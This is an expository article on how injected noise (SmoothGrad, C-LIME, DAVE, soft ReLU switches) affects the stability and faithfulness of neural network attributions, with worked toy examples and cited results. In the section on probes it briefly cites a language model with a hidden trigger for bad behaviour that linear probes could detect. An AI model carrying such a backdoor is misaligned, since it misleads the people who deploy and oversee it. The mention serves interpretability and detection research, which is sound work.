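# Injected Noise and the Stability of Neural Network Explanations

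## Where noise enters an explanation, and what stable and faithful mean

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. It computes the scores using weights, often millions or billions of numbers set by training, and nobody can tell from reading them why a given picture was classified as "gazelle". An explanation is a second calculation, meant to show a person what the first one depended on. Explanations often change when it seems they should not, such as after an invisible change to the picture or after someone trains the same network again. A common remedy is to add random noise somewhere, repeat the calculation many times and average the results. The average usually varies less, but it is harder to establish whether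 it also describes the network better, and researchers disagree about this.

### Attributions, probes and dictionaries

An attribution scores how much each input feature, such as a pixel or a word, mattered to the network's output on one input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write it as a vector φ(f, x), with one real number for each of the d features of an input x to a network f. A saliency map is an attribution for an image, drawn as a picture. The simplest is the raw gradient, ∂S(x)/∂x, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel at the exact input. A large entry means that the score would change steeply with a tiny change in that pixel.

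As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as a word's part of speech. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, cites a language model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, in which linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. A good probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

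A feature dictionary breaks activations into parts without anyone naming a property in advance. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector of activations h as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary: h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the features and the code z holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

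where the first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second pushes entries of the code towards zero, and λ sets the balance. People then look at the inputs that switch a feature on and try to say what they have in common.

### Why a raw gradient can jump

Many networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes its input on if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. Take a toy network with two inputs and a single such unit:

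f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

When x₁ is larger than x₂, the unit is on, the two x₂ terms cancel, and f equals x₁. When x₁ is smaller, the unit is off and f equals x₂. So the network computes the larger of its two inputs. At input A = (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the raw gradient is (1, 0), so only x₁ matters. At input B = (0.50, 0.51), the output is also 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so only x₂ matters. The two inputs differ by 0.01 in each coordinate and produce the same output, but their gradient explanations are perpendicular.

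A large network has the same geometry with far more pieces. Each pattern of active and inactive units corresponds to a region of input space, which *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) calls a polytope. The network is exactly linear inside each region, so its gradient is constant there and can jump at the border. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) tracked the derivatives for a single pixel along a short line from an image to a copy with faint noise added. The derivatives varied widely, even though a person could not tell the two images apart and the network classified every image along the line correctly.

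Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, deliberately searched for such jumps. They looked for tiny changes to ImageNet photographs that kept the predicted label the same but moved the saliency map as far as possible, and they found some that shifted the highlighted area to parts of the picture no person would call relevant. They had to replace the ReLUs with a smooth approximation for the search, because a ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear region and so gives the search no direction to follow. The altered images also shifted the saliency maps of the original ReLU network.

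### Where the noise goes in

Researchers inject noise at five places.

| Place | What the noise disturbs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Pixel values or their equivalent | Averaging raw gradients over noisy copies of an image (SmoothGrad) |
| Weights or units | The learned numbers, or whole units | Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers at some layer | Training a probe on noisy activations |
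| Dictionary code | The strengths z in an SAE | Drawing the code at random from a learned distribution |
| Masks | Numbers between 0 and 1 that partly or fully remove parts of an input or network | Hiding random patches of a picture |

The purpose of the noise matters more than where it is added. In SmoothGrad, the noise helps produce the explanation and the network stays unchanged. Noise can also be built into the model. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, analyse a training method in which each step follows the loss averaged over random disturbances of the weights, and in randomized smoothing the classifier is defined as the majority answer over many noisy inputs. Finally, noise can test an explanation obtained by other means. Barez and colleagues list Gaussian noise, matched to a layer's statistics, as one possible replacement for real activations when measuring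 how far performance falls. The same random numbers may serve all three purposes, and much confusion comes from applying a conclusion about one purpose to another. For example, if noisy training makes a network's maps smoother, the network itself has changed, and the smoother maps may describe the new network accurately.

### Four kinds of stability

Stability is how little an explanation varies under a specified change. The change has to be specified because a method can be stable under one change and unstable under another.

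Stability to input changes is what the toy network lacks. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure its absence by max-sensitivity, the largest distance between the explanation at x and the explanation at any input y within a radius r:

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r.

*The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) tests how explanations respond to a constant shift in the input. The researchers took a network that reads handwritten digits coded from 0 to 1, recoded the digits from −1 to 0, and adjusted the biases (the constants added in the first layer) to cancel the shift. The original and adjusted networks had identical outputs and raw gradients on every digit, but multiplying the gradient by the input, a popular variant, gave different maps. Averaging over noisy copies with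 SmoothGrad did not help, because it evens out small random differences rather than a constant shift, so SmoothGrad behaved like whichever method it was applied to.

Stability to retraining is how much an explanation stays the same when someone retrains the network or the explaining tool. A seed is the number that fixes all random choices in a training run, so two seeds give two independent runs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reran gradient attributions on networks that plan vehicle routes, with four seeds for each design. Stability depended on the level of detail compared. The stop with the highest score was the same in only about half of the comparisons, while the dominant broad family of features agreed 81 to 99 per cent of the time in most designs, though in some agreement fell to about 63 per cent. SAEs show a similar pattern. According to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than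 half of the features recur when only the seed changes, while broader clusters of meaning may be more stable.

Ye and Farnia changed the training data instead of the seed. They trained two image classifiers of the same design on separate sets of 500,000 photographs and compared the 500 highest-scoring pixels in each network's raw gradient. The overlap, as a share of all pixels in either set, was 0.061, or fewer than 60 pixels in common. Gaussian smoothing improved stability, doubling the overlap to 0.122, but this is still low.

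Stability to the random draw is a concern only when the method adds noise. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 to both inputs of the toy network at input A. Each noisy copy has gradient (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the long-run average is about (0.53, 0.47). With 50 copies, the random error is typically larger than the gap between those two values, so x₂ ranks above x₁ in roughly three runs out of ten. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. Smilkov and colleagues saw little visible change in their maps beyond 50 copies, but the order of pixels with similar scores can still depend on the draw after a map looks settled.

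The remaining kind of stability is stability to settings, above all to the noise scale σ, the standard deviation of the injected noise. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) tried a range of values and found that very small ones achieved little. With so little noise, nearly all the noisy copies stay in the same linear region as the original input, where the gradient is the same. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked best, and noted that the best level varied from image to image. Other settings matter too. Some methods score an input against a reference such as an all-black image, and Kindermans and colleagues showed that changing the reference can give a quite different map.

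### Faithfulness, and two things easily taken for it

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Researchers judge it by intervening on the network or its input, or by comparing the explanation with an answer known in advance. Barez and colleagues describe the interventional version, in which researchers replace a component with a reference value, measure how much the behaviour of interest changes, and check whether the explanation's scores agree with those changes.

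Ye and Farnia define fidelity error as the expected distance between a smoothed map and the unsmoothed map from the same network, and they prove an upper bound on it that grows with σ. Despite its name, fidelity error differs from faithfulness because it treats the raw gradient as the standard. In the toy network at input A, the raw map is (1, 0), the smoothed map is about (0.53, 0.47), and the distance between them is 0.67. Lowering x₂ by 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, as the raw map predicts, while the smoothed map predicts a drop of 0.047. Raising x₂ by 0.1 increases the output by 0.09. The raw map still predicts no change, while the smoothed map predicts a rise of 0.047, which is too small but closer. The fidelity error is 0.67 in both cases, but which map is more faithful depends on the intervention.

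Human approval doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Smilkov and colleagues had no known answers to compare with, so they judged maps by whether the highlights fell on the object, which tests whether a map agrees with a person's idea of the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this can be badly misleading. They compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the network, and the two looked strikingly alike. Guided BackProp, an established method, produced practically the same maps after they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

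### The constant map

Suppose an explanation highlights the same disc in the middle of the frame for every image and every network. It doesn't change when the input changes or the network is retrained, it involves no random draw, and it has no σ to set. It is perfectly stable by all four measures, but it carries no information about any network. Yeh and colleagues state formally that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is a "vacuous constant explanation".

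The disc's fault is that it ignores the network, not simply that it is constant. For a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w at every input, so the saliency map is the same for every picture. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) argues that the gradient should therefore not be read as saliency, since it cannot pick out what matters in a particular image. That objection is fair, but w still fully describes how the classifier responds to changes in its input. Unlike the disc, w would be different for a different classifier.

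So stability alone is never evidence of faithfulness. An unstable explanation can also be faithful, because if a network's response turns sharply at some point, a faithful map has to turn with it. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) makes stability under small disturbances an axiom of reliable explanation, but the disc satisfies that axiom too. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help uncover faithful ones. That is defensible as a way of choosing among explanations that already depend on the network. Yeh and colleagues offer some support, since in most of their experiments moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and their measure of fidelity, which compares an explanation's predictions with actual changes in the output. But the amount of smoothing matters, and without a separate check on faithfulness, we can't tell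 when to stop.

Behind this lies an older uncertainty about what the speckle in a raw gradient is. Smilkov and colleagues allowed that the scattered pixels might truly be central to the network's decision, or might be meaningless local variation. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) set these out as rival hypotheses, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called the matter uncertain while smoothing its own maps. Four views of injected noise have grown up around the problem:

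- Noise averages away an artefact: raw gradients jump because of how piecewise linear units fit together, and a local average is closer to what the network responds to.
- Smoothed attributions describe a different function, the smoothed model that results from averaging the network's output over noisy inputs, and may be accurate about that function while misleading about the original.
- Noise should be part of the model, in training or in use, so that the network people rely on is the same one that the stable explanation describes.
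- Noise belongs in the test: disturb the input or the network at random, and see whether the explanation predicts what happens.

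## The view that noise averages away an artefact of gradients

People who hold this view accept that the raw gradient is the correct derivative, but they say it measures something few users ask about. A derivative describes how the output responds to an infinitely small step, whereas someone who asks why a network classified a picture as "gazelle" wants to know about changes large enough to matter. If the slope swings up and down over tiny distances while the output hardly moves, its value at the exact input is close to arbitrary, and an average over the neighbourhood is a better summary. On this account, averaging over noise removes a part of the gradient that has almost no effect on what the network computes.

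### A ripple in one dimension

Take a function of a single input:

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(500x).

It never departs from the straight line f = x by more than 0.01, so on an ordinary plot from 0 to 1 the ripple would barely show. Differentiating multiplies the ripple by 500, however, and the slope is

f′(x) = 1 + 5 cos(500x),

which swings between −4 and 6. At x = 0 the raw slope is 6, and at x = 0.0063 it is −4. An explanation based on the raw slope would therefore reverse its sign over less than a hundredth of a unit.

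Now add Gaussian noise z with standard deviation σ to the input and average the slope over all possible draws. The cosine term shrinks by a factor that depends only on σ and the length of the ripple:

E[f′(x + z)] = 1 + 5 exp(−(500σ)²/2) cos(500x).

With σ = 0.01, the factor is about 0.000004, and the averaged slope is within 0.00002 of 1 everywhere. With σ = 0.002, the factor is 0.61, and the averaged slope still varies between about -2 and 4. One full ripple is 0.0126 long, and its ups and downs cancel only if the noise spreads the samples over much of that length.

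Each slope is accurate at its own scale. Between x = 0 and x = 0.1, the function rises by 0.097, while the averaged slope predicts 0.1 and the raw slope predicts 0.6. Between x = 0 and x = 0.001, it rises by 0.0058, while the averaged slope predicts 0.001 and the raw slope predicts 0.006. The view therefore also assumes that steps as small as 0.001 don't matter. This is reasonable for photographs, because an ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 and cannot record smaller changes to a pixel.

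The original SmoothGrad paper's main evidence that trained networks behave like the ripple is the single-pixel test from the previous section, in which the derivatives varied widely under faint noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, and Smilkov and colleagues plotted each derivative as a fraction of the largest entry in the whole gradient to check that the swings were not just variation among negligible numbers. Researchers call such rapid variation shattered gradients. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026), a paper on weather forecasting, traces noisy gradient maps to this problem and presents SmoothGrad as a way to reduce it. According to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025), earlier studies measured the noise in gradients and found that it grows with network depth. This fits the artefact view,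 since the designer chooses the depth, which has no obvious connection with which pixels show a gazelle.

### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad applies the averaging to images. The user picks a noise scale σ, usually as a percentage of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and makes n copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise on every pixel. For each copy, the user computes the gradient of the same class score S with respect to the pixels. The explanation is the mean of these n gradients:

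M̂(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇S(x + zᵢ), with each zᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The exact average over every possible noisy image can't be computed, so the average of n draws is used to approximate it. Smilkov and colleagues settled on noise of 10 to 20 per cent and about 50 draws. They displayed maps of natural photographs using absolute values, because the gradients for a ball are positive if it is lighter than its background and negative if it is darker. They also capped the values at about the 99th percentile, since a few extreme pixels could otherwise make the rest of the picture almost black.

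Averaging cancels a ripple only if the absolute values are taken afterwards. In the example above, the signed slopes average to 1 at σ = 0.01, but their absolute values average to about 3.2, because a slope of −4 then counts as 4. Software that averages absolute values therefore computes a different quantity, and Sarpong and Commey distinguish the two.

The 2017 experiments used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet, and a small network for handwritten digits. In a random sample of 200 images, the researchers found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients or Integrated Gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image to the input. Guided BackProp gave the sharpest maps but often failed on plain backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. The researchers also took pictures containing two objects, made a map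 for each class and subtracted one map from the other. SmoothGrad separated the objects best, again judged by eye.

None of this tested whether the maps predict the network's behaviour. Smilkov and colleagues called their explanation of why the method works a conjecture and asked for evidence for or against it. They also offered a rival explanation, that random noise might affect some image textures more than others. The link with plain backgrounds gives the rival explanation some support, because a general defect of gradients would not necessarily depend on what is behind the animal.

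The evidence also comes from much weaker noise than the recommended setting. The plotted derivatives fluctuated under invisible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The recommended noise is ten to twenty times stronger and easily visible. The plot supports averaging over imperceptible changes, but it doesn't show that everything removed by averaging over visible noise is equally meaningless. The settings have nevertheless lasted. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* used 10 per cent noise and 50 copies on a different network. It was also smoothing maps of a different quantity, which was how strongly each region of a training image influenced a later prediction.

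### The averaged gradient as a fitted line

The best theoretical support for the view came from a method that does not use gradients. LIME, an explanation method from 2016, makes many altered versions of an input, records the network's output on each, and fits a simple model to the results. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) defined a simplified version for continuous features, called C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, weights every noisy copy equally, and fits a linear function by least squares with no complexity penalty. The function's coefficients are the explanation. The paper proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation with unlimited samples.

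The proof is short for one input. Let p(z) be the density of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ². Its derivative is p′(z) = −(z/σ²) p(z), so integration by parts gives

E[f′(x + z)] = ∫ f′(x + z) p(z) dz = −∫ f(x + z) p′(z) dz = E[z f(x + z)] / σ².

This is Stein's lemma. It turns an average of slopes into an average of outputs, each multiplied by the noise that produced it. Now fit a line b + wz to the outputs by minimising

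E[(f(x + z) − b − wz)²].

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives E[z f(x + z)] − b E[z] − w E[z²] = 0. The noise has mean zero and variance σ², so w = E[z f(x + z)] / σ², which is the averaged slope again. With many features the same argument gives

w = Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where a is the noisy input and Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. If every feature receives independent noise of the same size, each feature's score is its covariance with the output, divided by σ².

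Agarwal and colleagues state the theorem for any function, but the integration by parts requires a function without jumps. ReLU networks meet this condition because only their slope jumps, not their output. The condition excludes decision trees, whose output jumps between constant values. Their gradient is zero almost everywhere, so SmoothGrad would return zeros, although a line fitted to a tree's outputs could still have a slope. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) derives the same equivalence more briefly, as one case of a general scheme that treats explanations as local approximations to a function. *GLIME* (2023) adds that the fitted weights approach the raw gradient as σ goes to zero.

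The equivalence means that the averaged gradient gives the weights of the linear function that best predicts the network's output across the noisy neighbourhood, regardless of how the map looks. These weights can predict the output much better than the raw gradient does. For the network from the previous section, which returns the larger of its two inputs, the raw gradient at A = (0.51, 0.50) is (1, 0). Over noisy copies of A with σ = 0.1, it accounts for about 8 per cent of the variance of the output, even with the best choice of constant term. The averaged gradient, about (0.53, 0.47), accounts for about 73 per cent.

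The averaged gradient does better in that comparison by construction, and even the best line can fit badly. How the fit changes with σ is more informative, because it distinguishes two cases that look alike in a raw gradient. For the ripple, a fitted line accounts for about 67 per cent of the variance at σ = 0.01 and 99.5 per cent at σ = 0.1, because the ripple becomes small relative to the overall trend. For the two-input network, the figure stays near 73 per cent however large σ becomes. The jump in that network's gradient marks a real switch between two rules, and averaging gives a compromise that is correct on neither side. "Artefact" is a fair word for the ripple but not for the switch. A ReLU network could contain both, and the speckle in a saliency map does not distinguish them.

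### What the robustness theorem guarantees

Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the averaged explanation cannot change abruptly. Suppose the gradient of f is never longer than G, and the noise is Gaussian with the same σ for every feature. Their theorem states that the explanations at two inputs x and x′ differ by at most

(G / 2σ) ‖x − x′‖.

In the proof, adding noise to two nearby inputs produces two distributions that overlap almost completely, so any bounded quantity has nearly the same average over both. More noise increases the overlap and tightens the bound, which does not depend on the number of input features.

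The constant is too small because one step of the proof drops a factor of two. The two-input network is a counterexample. Its gradient always has length 1, and inputs A and B are 0.0141 apart, so with σ = 0.1 the published bound allows the averaged maps to differ by at most 0.071. They differ by 0.080. Restoring the missing factor changes the constant to G/σ, which allows a difference of 0.141. The theorem's main conclusion still holds, and the averaged maps are much closer together than the raw maps, which differ by 1.41.

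The guarantee concerns only stability. Its proof uses only the fact that the averaged quantity is bounded, so it would still hold if an arbitrary bounded vector unrelated to the network replaced the gradient at each point. The guarantee also applies to the average over infinitely many draws. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the number of draws needed to bring SmoothGrad within ε of this limit grows as (G/ε)², times a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

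Averaging sampled gradients can be slow when the gradient swings widely. In the ripple example at σ = 0.01, the exact average is 1, but an average of 50 sampled slopes typically misses it by about 0.5. A line fitted to the outputs at the same 50 points misses by only about 0.1, because the ripple barely changes the outputs. This advantage does not extend to photographs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, and an ordinary least-squares fit needs at least that many noisy copies to have a unique solution, whereas SmoothGrad gets a value for every pixel from each copy.

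In the experiments that accompanied the theorems, SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 noisy copies, and SmoothGrad settled faster. The researchers used small networks, with 10 units per hidden layer, on simulated data, financial records of Polish companies and records of online shopping sessions. To test stability, they compared each explanation with those of ten slightly altered inputs. The largest difference fell towards zero as the number of noisy copies grew.

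These tests were undemanding in two ways. The networks used ELU units, whose slope changes gradually, so they lacked the abrupt changes in slope of a ReLU network. The main experiments on the company and shopping data also set σ to 1 after rescaling each feature to have a standard deviation of 1, so the noise added to one company's accounts was as large as the typical variation between companies. An average over so wide a range will hardly depend on which company is at the centre. The team also tried variances of 0.1 and 0.01 on the company data, and found that convergence took fewer copies when the noise was smaller.

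### Filtering the gradient before averaging

Recent versions of the idea try to identify the unstable part of the gradient and remove it directly. Wróbel and his co-authors did this for vision transformers, networks that cut an image into square patches, represent each patch by a vector, and repeatedly mix the vectors. The network computes the mixing weights from the image itself, through a mechanism called attention. In *DAVE* (2026), Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues write each layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where L(X) is a linear operation that depends on the input and B is a constant. The product rule then splits the derivative into two parts:

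derivative of F = L(X) + (change in L as X changes) applied to X.

The first part is what the layer does to this particular input. The second part is how that operation would change if the input changed. Wróbel and colleagues argue that this second part amplifies small fluctuations, and DAVE discards it.

The ripple shows why this can work. Written as L(x)·x, the function has L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(500x)/x, which stays between 0.98 and 1.02 near x = 0.5. The large swings in slope come from the discarded term, so no averaging is necessary. But the discarded term can also reflect an input's real influence. If a layer computes g(x₁)·x₂, where x₁ controls how much of x₂ passes through, the retained part attributes the output entirely to x₂, and the discarded part contains all of x₁'s influence. Attention has this structure, so DAVE can miss patches that matter only because they redirect attention.

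DAVE then flips the image at random, rotates it by up to 20 degrees and shifts it by up to a tenth of its width or height, and maps each result back to the original position before averaging. This suppresses grid patterns that come from the patches and stay in place when the image moves. DAVE also adds Gaussian noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does. For standard transformers, it mixes image and noise in random proportions, with weights of 0.5 for the image and 0.87 for the noise at the strongest setting. The final map is the average over 50 copies, multiplied by the input.

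One test arranged four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell in the correct quarter. A map with no information would score 25 per cent. Wróbel and colleagues built 500 such grids and tested four transformers:

| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × gradient | 32.7% | 30.3% | 30.0% | 33.3% |
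| SmoothGrad | 34.3% | 30.2% | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 63.5% | 65.8% | 51.3% |

SmoothGrad barely improved on input times gradient, and on two of the four networks it did slightly worse. If fine-grained fluctuation were the main problem with these gradients, averaging over noise should have helped more. The result suggests that much of the problem in transformers comes from structure that averaging does not remove, such as the patch grid. Smoothing helped more with B-cos transformers, which are designed to be easier to interpret. SmoothGrad scored about 60 per cent on them, against 56 for input times gradient, while DAVE scored 84 and 88 on the two models tested.

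DAVE's lead over the other rival methods was smaller than its lead over SmoothGrad. On ViT-B the best competitor reached 58.4 per cent. A second test measured the share of attribution inside a box drawn around the object, and another competitor beat DAVE on the same network by 80.8 to 78.6. The scores in the table are for the complete procedure, so they do not show how much of the gain comes from the noise and how much from the discarded term or the rotations.

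### Averaging the switches without sampling

In ReLU networks, a formula can approximate the effect of noise. A ReLU passes the gradient if its input Z is positive and blocks it otherwise, so it acts as a switch with value 1 or 0. If noise gives Z a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the average value of the switch is Φ(m/s), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. This average is near 1 when m is much larger than s, and near one half when m is close to zero compared with s.

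In the two-input network this replacement is exact. The single unit receives x₁ − x₂, which is 0.01 at input A. Noise of 0.1 on each input gives that difference a standard deviation of 0.141. The averaged switch is therefore Φ(0.01/0.141) = 0.53, and the gradient is (0.53, 0.47), which SmoothGrad approaches after thousands of draws.

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, apply the formula throughout a deep network. They use soft switches Φ(z/τ) only on the backward pass that computes the explanation, so the network's outputs do not change. The temperature τ, which they set to 0.6 for ReLUs, takes the place of the noise scale. They also soften max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several values, so that the backward pass shares credit between the largest value and those close to it. In attention and similar layers they hold the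 input-dependent operation fixed, much as DAVE does. They call the family of methods Semantic Pullbacks and the basic version SoftPullback. With many layers the formula only approximates averaging, because it treats the switches as independent when one noisy pixel can flip many of them together.

They compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table below gives results for ResNet50, a ReLU network, and PVT, a vision transformer. Infidelity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues, is the squared error when an explanation is used to predict how the output changes under a disturbance. Max-sensitivity is measured here relative to the size of the map. Lower is better for both. SmoothPullback averages SoftPullback over noisy inputs.

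| Method | ResNet50 infidelity | ResNet50 max-sensitivity | PVT infidelity | PVT max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 83.3 | 0.95 | 8.9 | 1.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 0.64 | 8.8 | 0.57 |
| SoftPullback | 6.0 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 1.07 |
| SmoothPullback | 8.1 | 0.22 | 5.0 | 0.52 |

On ResNet50, the soft switches cut infidelity by a factor of about 14 compared with the raw gradient, while SmoothGrad cut it by a fifth. SoftPullback was also faster, taking 0.10 seconds for ten images compared with SmoothGrad's 2.6. These results support the artefact view more strongly than any picture in the 2017 paper, because the softer explanation was both more stable and better at predicting the unchanged network's behaviour. Infidelity depended on the amount of softening, falling from 25.5 at τ = 0.3 to 6.6 at τ = 1. Adding input noise to the soft switches made both measures worse, perhaps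 because the switches already provided most of the useful averaging.

The infidelity test behind these figures replaced whole square patches with random values. This is a large change, and a local average should describe the effect of large changes better than a derivative does. The results confirm that soft switches describe ResNet50's response to changes of this size. They don't show whether the raw gradient is better for very small changes, as it is in the ripple example.

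The results for the transformer, PVT, are more mixed. Satkiewicz and colleagues did not soften its switches, because attention makes its units depend on one another and the assumption of independence is therefore hard to defend. SoftPullback still predicted the effect of disturbances better than the raw gradient, but it was slightly less stable, and SmoothGrad was nearly twice as stable as either. On both PVT and VGG, a second ReLU network, SmoothGrad also scored best of all the methods on a measure of whether disturbing pixels with higher attributions makes the output vary more. On PVT, combining a filtered gradient with sampled noise gave lower infidelity and sensitivity than either technique alone.

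## The view that smoothed attributions describe a different function

SmoothGrad averages a network's gradients at noisy copies of an input. This average is the exact gradient of the smoothed model, the function obtained by averaging the network's output over the same noise, rather than of the network that made the prediction. Proponents of this view therefore treat SmoothGrad as an accurate description of the smoothed model, not as a cleaner picture of the network. The smoothed model may or may not resemble the network, and in most applications nobody runs it.

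### The smoothed model

Call the smoothed model f̃, so that f̃(x) = E[f(x + z)], where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Raise input i by a small amount h. The smoothed output changes by the average of the changes at the noisy inputs:

f̃(x + heᵢ) − f̃(x) = E[f(x + z + heᵢ) − f(x + z)],

where eᵢ is 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Divide both sides by h and let h shrink to zero. The left side becomes the derivative of the smoothed model, and the right side becomes the average of the network's derivatives:

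∇f̃(x) = E[∇f(x + z)].

The right side is what SmoothGrad computes with unlimited draws. The argument still holds for a ReLU network, despite its kinks, because a random draw lands exactly on a kink with probability zero and the slopes stay bounded.

The toy network that returns the larger of its two inputs shows how much the two functions can differ. At input A = (0.51, 0.50), the network's output is 0.51. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed model's output is about 0.56, because noise often raises one of the inputs and the network returns the larger. If a rival class had a constant score of 0.55, the network would predict the rival class, but the smoothed model would not. The averaged gradient, about (0.53, 0.47), is exactly correct for the smoothed model, but in this case it would explain a prediction that the network did not make.

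Averaging the network f over Gaussian noise gives a smoothed model f̃ that can be differentiated any number of times, even where f has kinks. Ye and Farnia prove the corrected form of Agarwal and colleagues' bound, which limits how abruptly the smoothed gradient can change. The stability of SmoothGrad maps is therefore a property of f̃, and it holds no matter how much f̃ differs from f.

### When averaging reverses the ranking

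The drift can change which input looks important. Take a function of two inputs,

f(x₁, x₂) = 0.1x₂ + sin(10x₁),

at x₁ = 0. Raising x₁ by 0.1 changes the output by 0.84, while raising x₂ by 0.1 changes it by only 0.01. The raw gradient is (10, 0.1), which puts x₁ first. Now add noise with σ = 0.5. The slope in x₁ is 10 cos(10x₁), and its average is

10 exp(−(10 × 0.5)²/2) = 10 exp(−12.5) ≈ 0.00004.

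The slope in x₂ is 0.1 everywhere, so averaging doesn't change it. The smoothed gradient is about (0.00004, 0.1), and x₂ now ranks first, with a value more than 2,000 times that of x₁.

The smoothed attribution correctly describes the smoothed model. Averaging the output over the noise gives f̃ = 0.1x₂ + 0.000004 sin(10x₁), in which x₁ hardly matters. But the attribution misses the importance of x₁ to f itself, where x₁ accounts for 99.5 per cent of the output variance under the same noise.

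Averaging shrinks a wave sin(kx) by the factor exp(−(kσ)²/2), whatever the wave's height. The same algebra applied to the ripple in x + 0.01 sin(500x), where averaging looked like an obvious improvement. That ripple moved the output by at most 0.01 and the wave in x₁ moves it by 1, but enough noise removes both. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes averaging as filtering out unstable fluctuations while keeping the more informative attributions, but this is true only when the rapid variation is uninformative.

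For SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 is arguably too large here, since the noise spreads over more than one full wave. With σ = 0.1, the smoothed slope in x₁ is 6.1 and the ranking is right. The ranking reverses at σ ≈ 0.30, but the map itself doesn't show whether the chosen σ is above or below that value. Measuring how well the averaged gradient fits the output would help, since it is also the best linear fit over the noise. At σ = 0.5, it accounts for about half a per cent of the output's variance.

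### Absolute values, squares and variances

Much software averages the absolute values or squares of the gradients, and the identity then no longer applies. Sarpong and Commey point out that an average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model. If a map is the gradient of some function, the rate at which its first entry changes with x₂ must equal the rate at which its second entry changes with x₁, because both are the same second derivative. For f = x₁x₂, the gradient is (x₂, x₁) and the two rates are equal. The absolute values are (|x₂|, |x₁|). Near x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the first entry falls as x₂ rises while the second rises with x₁, so no function has this map as its gradient. Averaging over modest noise doesn't remove the mismatch. Smilkov and colleagues took absolute values after averaging, for display, which avoids this problem because it shows the size of the smoothed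 model's gradient without the sign.

Two variants drop the sign on purpose. SmoothGrad-Squared takes the mean of the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. Let g be the gradient for one pixel at a noisy input and m its mean. Then

E[(g − m)²] = E[g²] − 2mE[g] + m² = E[g²] − m²,

and rearranging gives

E[g²] = (E[g])² + Var(g).

SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of SmoothGrad plus VarGrad, pixel by pixel. For the worked example with σ = 0.5, the four maps are:

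| Map | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00004 | 0.1 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 50 | 0.01 |
| VarGrad | 50 | 0 |

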